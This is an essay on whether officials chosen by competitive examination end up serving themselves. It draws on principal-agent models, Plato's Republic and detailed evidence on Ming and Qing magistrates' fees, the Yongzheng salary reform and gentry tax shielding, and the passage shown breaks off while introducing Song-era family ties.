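# Self-serving bureaucracies chosen for competence, from imperial China to AI administrators

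## What it means for a competent bureaucracy to serve itself

A bureaucracy is the body of paid officials who carry out a government's work. They collect taxes, issue permits, run clinics and draft many of the rules that politicians or monarchs later sign. Historically, some offices passed from father to son, some were sold, and many went to politicians' friends. Competence selection means filling offices by tests of ability instead. Imperial China did this through competitive examinations, and Britain and the United States adopted the same method in the nineteenth century.

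An examination measures what a candidate can do, but not whose interests the candidate will serve in office. A clerk skilled enough to find a false entry in tax accounts is also skilled enough to hide one. Critics have long charged that officials chosen by examination ended up running government partly for themselves. Defenders answer that these officials governed better than the people they replaced, and that most of them did their jobs. The dispute now extends to AI systems, since governments have begun to give them decisions that officials used to make.

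### The argument for rule by the competent

Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

1. Some people can govern better than others, and a test can find them.
2. Once in office, those people will use their ability for the public.
3. So public offices should go to the people who pass the test.

The first premise has decent support. *Bureaucracy and Development* (Besley, Burgess and colleagues, 2022) compares countries over successive five-year periods. Within a country, a rise of one standard deviation in merit-based recruitment was associated with income per head about 2.5 percent higher in the next period. This is a correlation, and the paper leaves open which way the causation runs. It also reviews studies of individual officials, which find that people with higher entrance scores later perform better. Those studies compare only candidates who passed, so they cannot show how rejected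 candidates would have done. Under appointment by personal choice, British colonial governors with ties to the minister who appointed them got better posts and performed worse. In the eighteenth-century Royal Navy, by contrast, admirals under the pressure of war used their connections to promote better officers.

The second premise often goes unstated. The philosopher David Estlund makes it explicit in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), which discusses epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He asks the reader to grant for the sake of argument that the wise "would do what they thought best for the polity". He remarks that without some good will, an education might only make a bad person more dangerous.

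Estlund can grant this because he disputes a different step. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know more of them, but he denies that knowing more gives anyone authority over those who know less. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replied to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" That objection would apply even to a perfectly selfless official, and administrative history could not settle it. History can test the second premise, however, and the records of China, Prussia, the United States and Japan bear on it.

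The eleventh-century Chinese historian and statesman Sima Guang held that a ruler who cannot find a sage or a gentleman should choose a fool over a clever man without virtue. In an essay on talent and virtue, 施寬文 (Shi Kuanwen) traces the remark to Sima Guang's comments on the fall of Zhi Bo, a nobleman whose ability exceeded his character. Sima Guang thought many ministers with the same flaw had ruined their states.

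*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) tested whether ability and honesty vary separately. Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove any single lie, but an improbably high total was evidence of lying. About 34 percent of the students reported totals that honest rolling would produce less than one time in a hundred. Hanna and Wang then gave the task, with candy as the prize, to 165 government nurses whose attendance an earlier study had checked at random over two years. Nurses who reported dice totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which suggests that the task measures real dishonesty. Dice totals were not correlated with scores on short tests of ability in either group.

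Their theory had allowed for a worse result. In it, a person sits the civil service examination when

k + g(P, C) − e(A) > f(A).

Here k is the government wage, which is the same for everyone, and f(A) is the private wage, which rises with ability A. The term g(P, C) is whatever else a government job brings, through the satisfaction of public service (P) or through cheating (C). The effort of preparing for the examination is e(A), which falls with ability. Able people give up a good private wage to enter government, so something besides pay has to attract them, which could be the chance to steal. An examination that picked the most able applicants might then also pick the most corrupt. But able people also need less effort to prepare, which has the opposite effect, and if the two effects are equal, you can't infer motive from ability.

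The data fit that last case. Students with dice totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job, and the pattern was no stronger among high-ability students than among the others. This suggests that a harder examination would have little effect on the honesty of the service. However, the students only stated a preference, and the study did not track whether they took government jobs or how they behaved in them.

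### What counts as capture

Capture by officeholders is the steady bending of an office's powers or rules toward the interests of the people who hold it. The more familiar use of "capture" concerns outsiders. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, defines regulatory capture as regulation repeatedly serving the regulated industry instead of the public, through the industry's own intent and action. "Provider capture" is closer to capture by officeholders. *Middle Class Capture* (2021), an essay that draws on New Zealand debates, uses the term for cases where the people who supply a state service pursue their own interests at the expense of the people who use it.

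Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture becomes a demanding test when officials take the place of the industry. The pattern has to repeat, it has to favor the officials over the public, and the officials have to have worked for it. If a king exempts his officials from a tax to buy their loyalty, the exemption alone is the king's policy, not capture. If the officials then defeat every attempt to repeal it, it starts to look like capture.

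Carpenter and Moss also warn that people diagnose capture far too easily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would lean more toward the railroads' view as it got older. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture. Likewise, the fact that officials stood to gain from a rule makes capture plausible but does not establish it.

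Five kinds of conduct get mixed up in these arguments, and they call for different evidence.

In bribery, an official sells a decision. For example, a citizen who needs a permit hires a fixer, who passes money to the clerk. The clerk breaks the law, usually in secret, but the rules of the office don't change. Bribery gradually becomes capture when payment is routinely required to get anything done and superiors take a share.

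Officials don't need secrecy to benefit as a group from a legal privilege. Suppose the law exempts every official from a tax that their neighbors pay. An honest official benefits as much as a crooked one, so prosecuting individuals doesn't remove the privilege.

Slack is money or time that a bureau receives beyond the minimum it needs to do its work. If an office has a budget for ten clerks but needs only eight, the surplus goes to shorter days or comfortable furniture. Some slack is fraud, as when a nurse draws full pay for days spent at home. Besley and colleagues describe shirking as a theft of time. Much slack breaks no rule, and some is useful, since an office with no spare clerks cannot cope with an epidemic.

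Officials can also bend policy to protect their careers without taking bribes. A drug inspector, for example, might expect newspapers to print their name if they approved a bad drug, while patients who died during a two-year delay of a good drug would never know whom to blame. Delay would then be the safe choice for the inspector, whatever its effect on the public. *Over-Accountability* (2023) examines a general version of this problem, in which even a rational public rewards the wrong action because it is poorly informed. In such cases, closer supervision can make matters worse, and whoever hands out the rewards is partly at fault.

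Sincere error is different from capture. If a ministry's engineers forecast a demand for electricity that never comes, and the country pays for a dam it did not need, incompetence or bad luck is enough to explain the mistake. Errors that all go in the same direction are harder to classify. Estlund points out that educated people may share a bias that cancels the benefit of their education, even when they all mean well. If officials come mostly from prosperous city families, policy may come to favor prosperous cities without anyone intending it. One way to tell such a bias from capture is to show the officials the error and see how they respond. Those who were honestly mistaken have a reason to change course, while those who profit from the mistake have a reason to dispute the figures. This test is far from perfect, because people easily believe what benefits them.

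### Why officials are hard to supervise

A car owner who hires a mechanic faces the principal-agent problem. The owner wants the car fixed cheaply, the mechanic would like a larger bill, and only the mechanic knows what is wrong with the engine. In government, the agent is the official, and the principal is the ruler, legislature or public that the official is supposed to serve. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, writes that the best decision for the principal depends on information that only the agents hold, and that the agents would like that information used differently.

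Officials have an information advantage when they know things about costs, cases or results that their principal does not. This advantage does harm only when their aims also differ from the principal's. If officials want what the legislature wants, their superior knowledge is simply useful. Some principals know the work as well as their agents do, so the advantage does not always exist. The model cannot be used to determine which situation applies in a given case.

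Private firms have remedies for self-serving employees that governments mostly lack. As Besley and colleagues note, governments do not sell most of what their officials produce, so its value can't be judged by a market price. Officials are also hard to fire, and their pay rarely depends on results. Where results are easy to count, rewarding them can distort the work, as when teachers who get bonuses for test scores neglect the rest of the children's education. Selecting for competence instead changes who becomes an official, but an ability test screens for only one of the traits that make up an official's character.

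Choosing officials for competence may even widen the gap between their aims and those of the people they serve, because experts are harder to check than amateurs and may hold strong views. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model a legislature that wants its officials to acquire knowledge that takes effort to learn and is valuable only inside the agency. The legislature can offer them discretion, or room to decide matters for themselves. Discretion appeals only to officials who care how policy turns out, so it gives only them a reason to study and stay on. A legislature that behaves sensibly therefore ends up with an expert agency full of people with preferences of their own.

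A zealot of this kind need not be self-serving. An official who spends thirty years pressing for cleaner rivers may defy the legislature without gaining anything personally. There is also evidence that dedication to a purpose improves ordinary work. Besley and colleagues report an experiment in Pakistan in which putting more emphasis on the job's mission led health workers to perform better, including on unrewarded tasks.

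### Plato's guardians

The oldest surviving plan for rule by the able already treats selection for ability as insufficient. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates designs a city whose rulers, the guardians, must pass tests from childhood onward. Examiners first set them tasks in which they might forget their duty to the city or be tricked out of it. They then put them through hardship and competition, and finally expose them to frights and pleasures to see who keeps his composure. The examiners are testing directly for loyalty, which a written examination hardly measures.

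Socrates still does not trust the outcome. He compares the soldiers who assist the rulers to sheepdogs, and says that the worst thing a shepherd could do is raise dogs that turn on the flock. He suggests that the chief safeguard would be a really good education. His companion Glaucon answers that these men have surely had one, but Socrates will not affirm it. At the end of Book III, he goes on to regulate how the guardians live. They may own only necessities, and their houses and storerooms must be open to others. They eat together like soldiers on campaign, live on a stipend that leaves nothing over at the end of the year, and may not touch gold or silver. If they ever acquire private land, houses and coin, he says, they will turn from helpers of their fellow citizens into "enemies and masters".

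Adeimantus, another companion, objects at once that these men will not be very happy, since the city belongs to them but they get none of the enjoyment that owners expect. Socrates replies that the aim is the happiness of the whole city and not of one class. As the objection suggests, a state that denies its officials every private advantage has to find able people willing to serve on those terms, or raise them to be willing. In Book V Plato extends the rule from property to families, which he evidently also saw as a private interest, so that no guardian will take whatever he can get for a separate house with a wife and children of his own.

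The writer who imagined this city believed firmly in rule by the wise, yet thought the second premise needed support from institutions. The city was hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how real officials behave.

### Four questions to ask of any bureaucracy

If selection does not guarantee that officials will act in good faith, whether they serve themselves will depend on their situation as well as their character. Four questions cover most of what matters about that situation.

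1. What did the officials want? Income, security and a future for their children are the obvious answers, and the economist William Niskanen proposed larger budgets. Some wanted a particular policy. The philosopher Hegel claimed that officials had no interest separate from the public's, and that claim deserves a test like any other.
2. What did they know that their principal did not? An official who alone knows the true tax yield of a district can do things that an official with a published ledger cannot.
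3. Who controlled entry, pay and removal? Officials who set the examination, fix their own salaries or judge their own misconduct hold powers that ordinary employees lack.
4. What restrained them? Courts, auditors, newspapers, rival offices and professional pride are all candidates, and some of them work only on paper.

The nurses in Hanna and Wang's study are a small test case. Some of them wanted days off, and they knew better than their distant superiors whether they were at work. Government pay in India tends to depend on seniority, not the quality of work, so they lost little by being absent. When an earlier experiment raised nurses' attendance, babies in the area were born heavier.

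## How officials in Ming and Qing China lived off their offices

### The examinations and the magistrate

The Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties recruited their officials mainly through examinations at three levels. Candidates took the first in their home county and prefecture, the second in the provincial capital, and the third in Beijing. The lowest degree, *shengyuan*, brought social standing but seldom a post. The provincial degree, *juren*, made a man eligible for minor office, and the metropolitan degree, *jinshi*, usually led to a better post. Nearly all men could enter, as *The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2018) points out, though some people bought their degrees instead. Candidates had to memorize Confucian texts of more than 400,000 characters. These texts were largely moral teaching, so the examiners were in a sense testing for virtue, though they tested only how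 well candidates could write about it.

Most people knew the government through their county magistrate. There were about 1,500 counties, and *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011) puts their average population at slightly over 100,000 in 1700 and nearly 300,000 in 1850. The magistrate collected the land tax, which supplied most of the state's revenue, and heard every court case in the county. He also looked after the granaries, the jail and the city wall. A farmer who thought his tax bill was wrong had to complain to the man who had issued it. In England in 1636, by comparison, Charles I had to justify a tax to twelve judges, who ruled for him seven to five.

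The emperors restricted and monitored these men. A magistrate could not serve in his home county, and he changed posts every three to five years. His superiors reviewed him every three years, and 56 censors attached to the provinces looked for misconduct. But the reviews depended heavily on whether the county had delivered its full tax quota on time, which Beijing could check. Beijing had no easy way to find out how much more the magistrate had collected.

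### Salaries and budgets that did not cover the work

The Ming fixed its salary schedule in 1392, at between 60 and 1,044 piculs (a bulk measure) of grain a year, and kept it for the rest of the dynasty. By the fifteenth century the treasury was paying about half of each salary in goods such as silk, cotton cloth and pepper. *High Corruption Income in Ming and Qing China* (Ni and Pham, 2005), drawing on the historian Ray Huang, reports that by 1434 the goods were worth about 4 percent of the amount due. It also reports that some officials received confiscated clothing in 1432, and that others received peas in 1472 that turned out to be fit only for horses.

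The Qing also paid officials little. A magistrate's salary was 45 taels of silver a year (a tael was about 37 grams), and a governor-general, who usually ran two or more provinces, received 180. By Sng's estimate, feeding and clothing one person cost about 6.8 taels in 1800, so a magistrate's salary would have supported six or seven people. According to *The Magistrate's Tael* (Zelin 1984), magistrates needed at least two private secretaries, who specialized in law and finance, at around 100 taels each, so the salary would not have paid for even one.

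The county office, like the magistrate who ran it, was short of money. Until the late sixteenth century, local people had supplied much of its labor, firewood and stationery directly, and outsiders found it hard to count these things or take a share. A series of tax reforms then converted these dues into silver, which the central government and the army began to take. In 1685 the provinces kept about 21 percent of the land and head taxes. The only complete breakdown Zelin found was for Shanxi province in 1722, where 84 percent of the money kept went to the army and the imperial post. That left about 1,500 taels per county for local expenses, part of which belonged to higher offices. This money covered official salaries and the wages of some messengers and guards, but it paid nothing to the clerks, who could number several hundred in a county.

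### Surcharges and customary fees

Magistrates got the rest from taxpayers. Silver lost a little weight when smiths melted it into ingots for shipment, so magistrates added a percentage, called the meltage fee, to each tax bill. The Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, privately thought 10 percent tolerable. Nian Gengyao, a governor-general in the northwest, told him that surcharges there had reached 40 or 50 percent of the tax.

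Other methods were harder to see. A magistrate could add a hundredth or a thousandth of a tael to every bill. Few households noticed, and in a rich county this might bring in several thousand taels. He could also use heavy scales, or let people pay in copper coins at a bad exchange rate. Some magistrates used hooks to lift packets of silver out of the locked tax chests, then reported the stolen taxes as unpaid.

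Much of this money moved up the hierarchy as customary fees. Officials gave silver to their superiors on birthdays, at the four main festivals and when a superior took up his post, and they paid a further percentage when they delivered taxes. Custom set the amounts, which changed little from one official to the next. In 1724 one governor-general admitted to receiving 47,110 taels in festival gifts from his subordinates, about 260 times his salary. The Board of Revenue in Beijing, which audited the provinces' accounts, also expected a fee for approving them. One official complained at the time that the Board would reject sound accounts over a few taels if the fee was missing, but approve accounts with millions wasted once it was paid.

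The fees also weakened supervision. A governor who paid for his office with gifts from his magistrates had good reason not to impeach them. When a magistrate left a deficit behind, the governor would often make the next magistrate accept the false accounts. The new magistrate usually complied, since he expected to need the same favor later.

### How much officials took

Nobody recorded the total, so historians have to infer it. In a 1962 study of gentry income, Chang Chung-li used the records of clans, which were large kinship groups with common treasuries. Clans expected members who held office to contribute according to rank. In one clan, prefects and higher officials owed twice as much as a magistrate, and secretaries owed a fifth as much as a magistrate. Chang took these ratios as a guide to relative incomes and converted them into silver using a censor's report that a magistrate made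 about 30,000 taels a year beyond his legal pay. He then multiplied the income for each rank by the number of officials at that rank.

Around 1880, 23,000 officials shared about 115 million taels a year in extra income, roughly 18 times their combined legal income of about 6.3 million taels. More than half of the extra income went to the top 1,700 officials.

Every figure in this estimate is a multiple of the 30,000 taels, which is weakly supported. Hickey (1991), in *Fee-Taking, Salary Reform, and the Structure of State Power*, notes that it rests on evidence from three counties and contrasts it with the writings of Liu Yu, a magistrate in Sichuan in the 1860s. Liu wrote that magistrates there received at least 3,000 or 4,000 taels in customary fees, and quite commonly 10,000 or more. With 10,000 as the base, Chang's method would give about 38 million taels, still six times legal income.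 The method may also count some silver twice. If a magistrate collected 30,000 taels and passed 10,000 to his superiors, adding up everyone's receipts would include that 10,000 at both levels.

Ni and Pham instead ask how much an official could take before taking more became self-defeating. They assume that a magistrate knew the villagers well enough, and controlled enough of what they needed, to charge each of them as much as they would bear. In effect he levied a "corruption tax", a share b of whatever the farmer had left after legal taxes. A farmer who keeps less of the harvest puts less work into it, so the harvest shrinks as b rises. If labor's share of output is α and land's share is 1 − α, the official's take is proportional to

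b(1 − b)^(α/(1 − α)).

This is largest when b = 1 − α, which is land's share, so the official collects what a landlord would charge in rent, even from farmers who own their land. Sharecropping contracts suggest that α was about 0.6. The corruption tax would then have been 40 percent, and a small landowner would have lost about 45 percent of output with legal taxes included.

Applying this to farmers with a surplus around 1873, Ni and Pham estimate that corrupt income was 14 to 22 times official income, and that about 22 percent of farm output went to 0.4 percent of the population. By their formula, corrupt income is only about 8.5 percent of farm output, though Sng cites the full 22 percent as extra-legal income. Another 10 percent is rent on land owned by the gentry, the class of degree-holding families. The rest is meant to be official pay, but the formula counts 60 percent of the land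 tax as pay, although Ni and Pham put salaries at only 8 percent of that tax. Correcting this lowers the total to about 19 percent.

The first estimate contains a similar slip. The formula uses only the salaries of rural officials, which Ni and Pham put at 60 percent of the total, but the calculation divides by all officials' salaries. Following the formula would give a ratio between about 23 and 36. Ni and Pham regard the closeness of their result to Chang's as support for both, but the slip makes this support weaker than it looks. They also acknowledge that the model gives the most that officials could have taken, and that some may have taken less.

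### Why a corrupt official had little reason to stop at a small bribe

On paper, Qing law punished bribery severely. An official who took up to 15 taels for an unlawful favor faced 70 to 100 blows with heavy bamboo, which Ni and Pham think would have killed most adults. The penalty for taking more than 80 taels was death by strangulation. Because even a small bribe carried such a severe penalty, an official who had taken one had little more to fear from taking much larger bribes.

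Punishment was also rare. Records of the Qianlong emperor's sixty-year reign (1736–1795) contain about 400 impeachments, many of which never led to a prosecution. If 20,000 officials served at any one time, for three years each, about 400,000 men passed through office, and roughly one in a thousand was impeached. Let q be the chance of punishment, S the legal salary, B the corrupt income and D the penalty. An official who cares only about expected income stays honest if

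S > (1 − q)(B + S) − qD.

Ni and Pham set D, the loss an official suffers if punished, at 50 times salary. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, an official is better off honest until corrupt income passes about 5.7 times salary. If the chance is one in a thousand, he is better off corrupt once corrupt income reaches about 5 percent of salary. They put potential corrupt income in 1400 at around 5.4 times salary, which suggests that slightly better pay might have kept early Ming officials honest. By 1750, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment, salaries would have had to rise more than 250-fold to keep officials honest, which would have cost more than the empire's entire farm output.

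The one-in-a-thousand figure probably understates the danger. Sng mentions many magistrates who lost rank or office because of "unfavorable public sentiments", which usually meant that the local gentry had forced them out. This mainly protected the gentry, and magistrates could still extract money from commoners, who had no allies among the censors. The risk also did not rise reliably with the size of the theft. Fusong, the governor of Zhejiang, was impeached in 1793 for soliciting money to build his mother an excursion boat. The sum was only a few thousand taels, but the emperor already suspected him because of administrative failures, and Fusong was executed.

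### The Yongzheng reform

The Yongzheng emperor, who succeeded Kangxi at the end of 1722, inherited a treasury of only 8 million taels and found large sums missing in the provinces. He assumed that officials had stolen the money and gave them three years to repay it. He also set up a separate office to audit the accounts and refused to let anyone use the meltage fee to cover the losses. His father had tolerated the fee in private but refused to legalize it: "How can I bear the stigma of one who approves of surcharges?" Zelin argues that the audits gradually revealed that, although some of the money had been stolen, much of it had paid for ordinary government work that had no legal budget.

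Under a policy the emperor introduced in the 1720s, each province collected a fixed surcharge on the land and head taxes, averaging about 12 percent, and kept the proceeds. Part of the money went into a fund for public expenses, and the rest paid officials an allowance called *yanglian*, or "nourishing honesty". A magistrate received an allowance of between 400 and about 2,260 taels a year, on top of his salary of 45 taels.

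Historians disagree about how well the reform worked. Ni and Pham conclude that it did little, because even the new allowances were small compared with what officials could extort. But this conclusion comes from a model that uses a punishment rate from the following reign, when enforcement may have been laxer. Zelin, who worked from the archives, judges the reform much more favorably. She argues that adequate funds removed the need for institutionalized corruption and let local governments budget and plan construction for the first time. I see no reason in the model to set her evidence aside.

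The improvement did not last. The Qianlong emperor was uneasy about a policy that looked like a tax increase but did not want to repeal his father's work. Prices rose, and Hickey notes that the government never set a rule for raising the allowances with the cost of holding office. Ma and Rubin, following Zelin, put more weight on senior officials, who took the surcharge revenue from the magistrates when money was short. The magistrates then went back to collecting fees. Some officials even resisted increases in their allowances, because their superiors could see legal income and take it. In 1908, magistrates in Hunan received an average of only 675 taels in honesty allowances.

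### How much of this was corruption

In 1723 investigators accused Zhuang Chengzu, a magistrate in Sichuan, of levying an illegal 10 percent surcharge. Zhuang admitted collecting 2,167 taels and produced a list of expenses that came to slightly more than that. It included 320 taels for the wages of messengers and guards, 482 for repairs to the Confucian temple, and other sums for work on the city wall, the jail, a charity school, a granary and a bridge. Zhuang was defending himself and faced other charges, so the list may not be accurate. Still, these were a magistrate's duties, and the state had given him no money for them. He Shi, a magistrate in Zhejiang, spent tax money on rice for hungry families. When tidal waves left them unable to repay it, he had to sell his property to reimburse the treasury.

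Fees also covered large running costs. In the last years of the Qing, a magistrate employed at least five or six secretaries and advisers, each paid 500 to 1,000 taels. Liu Yu estimated that superiors demanded gifts worth 10,000 to 15,000 taels a year. Hickey infers that even a frugal magistrate had to collect at least 10,000 taels, and 20,000 in the busier counties, to meet expenses. A magistrate's private profit may therefore have been much less than Chang's 30,000 taels.

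Only some of these expenses were public business, though. The secretaries did work that the county needed, but a birthday present to the governor mostly bought his goodwill, even if he spent some of it on his own clerks. Many magistrates were also paying off debts from their years of waiting for a post, including those for the bribes that finally got them one.

The emperors caused the shortage of funds by setting low salaries and claiming nearly all the legal taxes, so it is not obvious that officials had captured the system. But officials helped keep the arrangement going. Zelin finds that magistrates often preferred informal money, despite its risks, to the closer supervision that a proper budget would have brought. They also falsified their accounts, which kept Beijing from learning what local government really cost.

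### Why the emperors put up with it

Sng's explanation is the size of the empire. When rebels took the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometers away. A ruler who cannot watch his officials has to expect them to overcharge the public. If he also sets high taxes, the two burdens together may cause a revolt, so he keeps the legal tax low. If this is right, taxes should be lower where supervision is harder. Sng finds that land tax per head was lower far from Beijing than near it, even after allowing for other regional differences. Sng and Moriguchi compare China with Japan, a much smaller country, where the state taxed more and provided more local public goods per head, though the two countries also differed in many other ways.

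Ma and Rubin think that an emperor might have avoided supervising his officials even if he could have done it cheaply. No court could stop him from seizing an official's wealth, so his promise of high pay was worth little. If he could see everything an official earned, he would be tempted to dismiss the official and seize it whenever he would gain more than a replacement would cost. Hidden income was safer, so the emperor could attract officials by paying them little, asking them to send him little revenue, and not looking closely at the fees they collected, which were in effect a wage.

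Both theories fit the low legal taxes. In the second half of the eighteenth century, the central government's revenue per head equaled about 1.3 days of an unskilled worker's wages, compared with 12.6 days in England. In *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911*, Deng (2021) gives a more traditional explanation based on the Confucian ideal of benevolent rule, backed by the threat of rebellion. That can explain why emperors kept the tax low, but not why they let officials add so much to it.

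The decay of the Yongzheng reform supports Ma and Rubin's account, since senior officials did seize the money once it became legal and visible. They also point to the Maritime Customs, which foreign administrators such as Robert Hart ran in the late nineteenth century. Its staff had good pay, stable jobs and protection from seizure, and corruption was relatively low. But the early Qing emperors required detailed annual accounts from every county and encouraged officials to report to them in secret, which rulers who preferred not to know probably wouldn't have done. I think Sng's account of weak supervision explains more of the system's origins, and Ma and Rubin's explains more of why reform was so hard to sustain.

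### The contrast with the Song

The Song dynasty (960–1279) also held examinations, but Ni and Pham argue that its officials behaved better. In 1012 their salaries ranged from 96 to 4,800 strings of copper cash. A string was worth roughly a picul of grain, so a top official earned more than four times as much as his Ming counterpart in 1392. Local administrators' own assistants watched them, as did supervisory agencies. To be promoted, an official needed a superior to sponsor him and personally guarantee his integrity.

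The comparison does not isolate the effect of pay or supervision. The Song state collected far more revenue and had dangerous neighbors, which Ni and Pham think gave it a reason to keep its officials in check. The Ming also relied more heavily on examinations than the Song had. And the Qing had many checks too, including regular transfers, censors, and rules that made governors liable for shortages they failed to report. Money undermined those rules, because a governor who exposed a magistrate risked revealing the gifts he had accepted from him.

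## Tax privileges and family advantage among China's examination graduates

Most men who passed the lowest examination never became officials, so they had no customary fees to live on. But the degree itself excused them from labor service, the unpaid work that the government demanded of ordinary households, and a magistrate could not have them beaten as he could a commoner. The law gave these privileges to every degree-holder, and degree-holders' neighbors found ways to share in them.

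### How neighbors sheltered their land

Labor service could ruin a family. In Jiangnan, the rich region around the lower Yangzi, one of the worst duties was collecting the neighbors' taxes. *Tax Farming by the Gentry* (Yamamoto 1999) quotes Ye Mengzhu, a seventeenth-century Shanghai writer, on households with only a few mu of land (a mu is about a sixth of an acre) that had to collect from landowners with several hundred. A small farmer could not make a powerful family pay. When the deadline passed, he had to cover the shortfall himself, often with a loan he could never repay, and the county might also have him whipped.

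A landowner without a degree could escape by registering his land under the name of a man who had one. He usually paid for the favor, and some degree-holders ended up owning the land. The county still needed the same amount of labor, so the work fell on whoever was left. If degree-holders hold a share s of the land, the burden on each remaining acre rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s).

The scholar Gu Yanwu (1613–1682) calculated the burden for a county with 100,000 qing of land (a qing is 100 mu). If licentiates, the holders of the lowest degree, had half the land, everyone else did twice their share of the work, and if licentiates had nine-tenths, everyone else did ten times their share. As the burden grew, people had more reason to seek a degree-holder's protection.

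### How gentry came to pay other people's taxes

In 1666, Li Fuxing, the magistrate of Lou county in Jiangnan, tried to solve the problem by abolishing people's duty to collect taxes from their neighbors and telling taxpayers to put their own silver into a chest at the county office. Other counties copied him, and in 1724 the Yongzheng emperor praised the method.

Small farmers who paid their taxes in person had to face the clerks alone. An official named Shan Choushu reported in 1726 that poor farmers could not judge the purity of their silver and feared arrest if it came up short on the government's scales. Many preferred to hand the money to someone the clerks would not dare to cheat. This practice, called *baolan*, was illegal. Clerks and village headmen did it too, but Yamamoto argues that degree-holders offered the surest protection.

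If a farmer had put his land under a degree-holder's name, the tax register listed the degree-holder as the owner. The degree-holder was therefore responsible for delivering the tax, but he often kept it. The magistrate of Baocheng, a county in the northwest, complained that if a clan had even one licentiate, the whole clan's grain tax ended up with him because the collectors did not dare to visit his house.

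A degree-holder could also profit without taking anything from the treasury. Gu reported surcharges of 20 to 30 percent on bills of a tael or more, mostly owed by large landowners who could resist, and 50 to 60 percent on smaller bills. Twenty farmers who each owed half a tael would therefore pay a total of 15 to 16 taels if they paid separately. A degree-holder who combined their taxes into a single 10-tael bill would pay only 12 to 13, and could keep the difference or share it with the farmers.

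So the farmers were partly customers, though they took a risk, because the county could demand more payment from them if the degree-holder failed to pay. Families outside the arrangement were worse off, since they did the labor that the others had escaped.

Magistrates mostly let it happen. Wang Chaoen, a judicial official, explained in 1728 that magistrates wanted the gentry to speak well of them, and that the gentry would turn on anyone who taxed them as strictly as commoners. Some magistrates hid the gentry's arrears by recording them as commoners' debts. Much of this evidence comes from officials who were explaining to the throne why taxes were late and had reason to blame the gentry. Their reports do not show what share of the tax the gentry handled.

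### Gu Yanwu's case against the licentiates

Gu knew the licentiates from experience, having become one at 13. He failed the provincial examination more than once and later bought a place in the Imperial College, the state academy in the capital. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing, the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself, and the Manchus then took the city. Gu refused to serve their new dynasty and spent much of his life studying how the country should be governed.

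In his essay on licentiates, he estimated that there were half a million or more of them, multiplying an assumed 300 per county by the number of counties. He thought that 70 percent wanted the degree only to protect themselves and their families, and that 70 to 80 percent had got it through bribery or influence. He was angry, and these figures are guesses.

His explanation is more convincing than his numbers. A family without a degree was exposed to labor service, beatings and bullying by petty functionaries, so he thought it was natural to want a way out, and not a sign that licentiates were unusually wicked. As long as a degree offered that protection, people looking for it would crowd into the schools, and the government would find few men of talent there.

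Gu also wrote that licentiates used their position to go in and out of government offices and influence decisions, and that they ganged up on magistrates who opposed them. If an official disciplined one of them, the others accused him of slaughtering scholars. The few people who understood the problem had usually been licentiates themselves, so they kept quiet.

Gu proposed to separate learning from protection. The government would abolish the existing licentiates and support at most 20 students in each county, chosen for a real knowledge of the classics and history. Families who only wanted protection could buy a noble rank with grain. This might have improved the schools, but the remaining commoners would still have had to do the exempt families' work. Gu also suggested giving magistrates permanent posts that could pass to their heirs, which would tie their families' interests to the county's.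 He recognized that this might give one family too much power, and proposed to prevent it by choosing better men at the start.

### Two clashes with the throne

The best test of whether degree-holders had captured the tax system is what happened when the Qing government tried to limit their privileges.

In 1661 four Manchu regents ruled for the child Kangxi emperor, as *Policies and Institutions of the Oboi Regency 1661–1669* (2011) describes. That year the governor responsible for much of Jiangnan sent Beijing a list of degree-holders who had not paid their taxes in full. Histories usually put the number at 13,517, most of them licentiates. The government took away degrees and posts with little regard for how much each man owed. The best-known victim, Ye Fang'ai, had placed third in the highest examination two years earlier and reportedly lost his post over a debt of a thousandth of a tael.

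Some of the men on the list may have owed tax on land that belonged to their neighbors, since the registers did not distinguish it from their own. The regents probably also had political motives, because Jiangnan had resisted the Manchu conquest. The case showed that the throne could punish thousands of graduates at once, but it did not end the practice. In 1730, investigators in Jiangsu, which covered much of the same area, still named baolan by the gentry as the chief cause of late taxes.

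The clash of 1724 began over labor for Yellow River flood works in Henan province, which needed more than 7,000 laborers a year. The gentry had avoided contributing. Tian Wenjing, the province's financial commissioner, ordered every household to supply labor in proportion to its land, whether or not it included a degree-holder. In Fengqiu county, licentiates organized an examination boycott in protest. The Yongzheng emperor treated the boycott as a crime against the state and had its leaders executed. That same year he abolished the tax categories "official household" and "scholar household," which degree-holders had used to shelter other people's land.

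The emperor won the confrontation, but the practice survived. Around 1730, inspectors in northern China still worried that the abolished categories were in use. The Yongzheng emperor had threatened offenders with death, but his successor often had to relax the rules. In the 1820s a magistrate near Beijing complained that rich gentry were exempting their relatives' and friends' land as well as their own. Yamamoto concludes that the government came to accept baolan as a necessary evil because it could not collect taxes in the countryside without local help.

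This capture was limited, because graduates could not openly defend their privilege against a determined emperor. But as local gentry they stayed in the county, so they could wait out a magistrate, who left after a few years.

### Family ties and the Song reforms

Most of the people in these disputes held no office. Senior officials also had families and land to protect, and they could influence national policy directly. *Blood is Thicker Than Water* (Wang 2022) tests whether family ties predicted Song officials' positions on a major reform.

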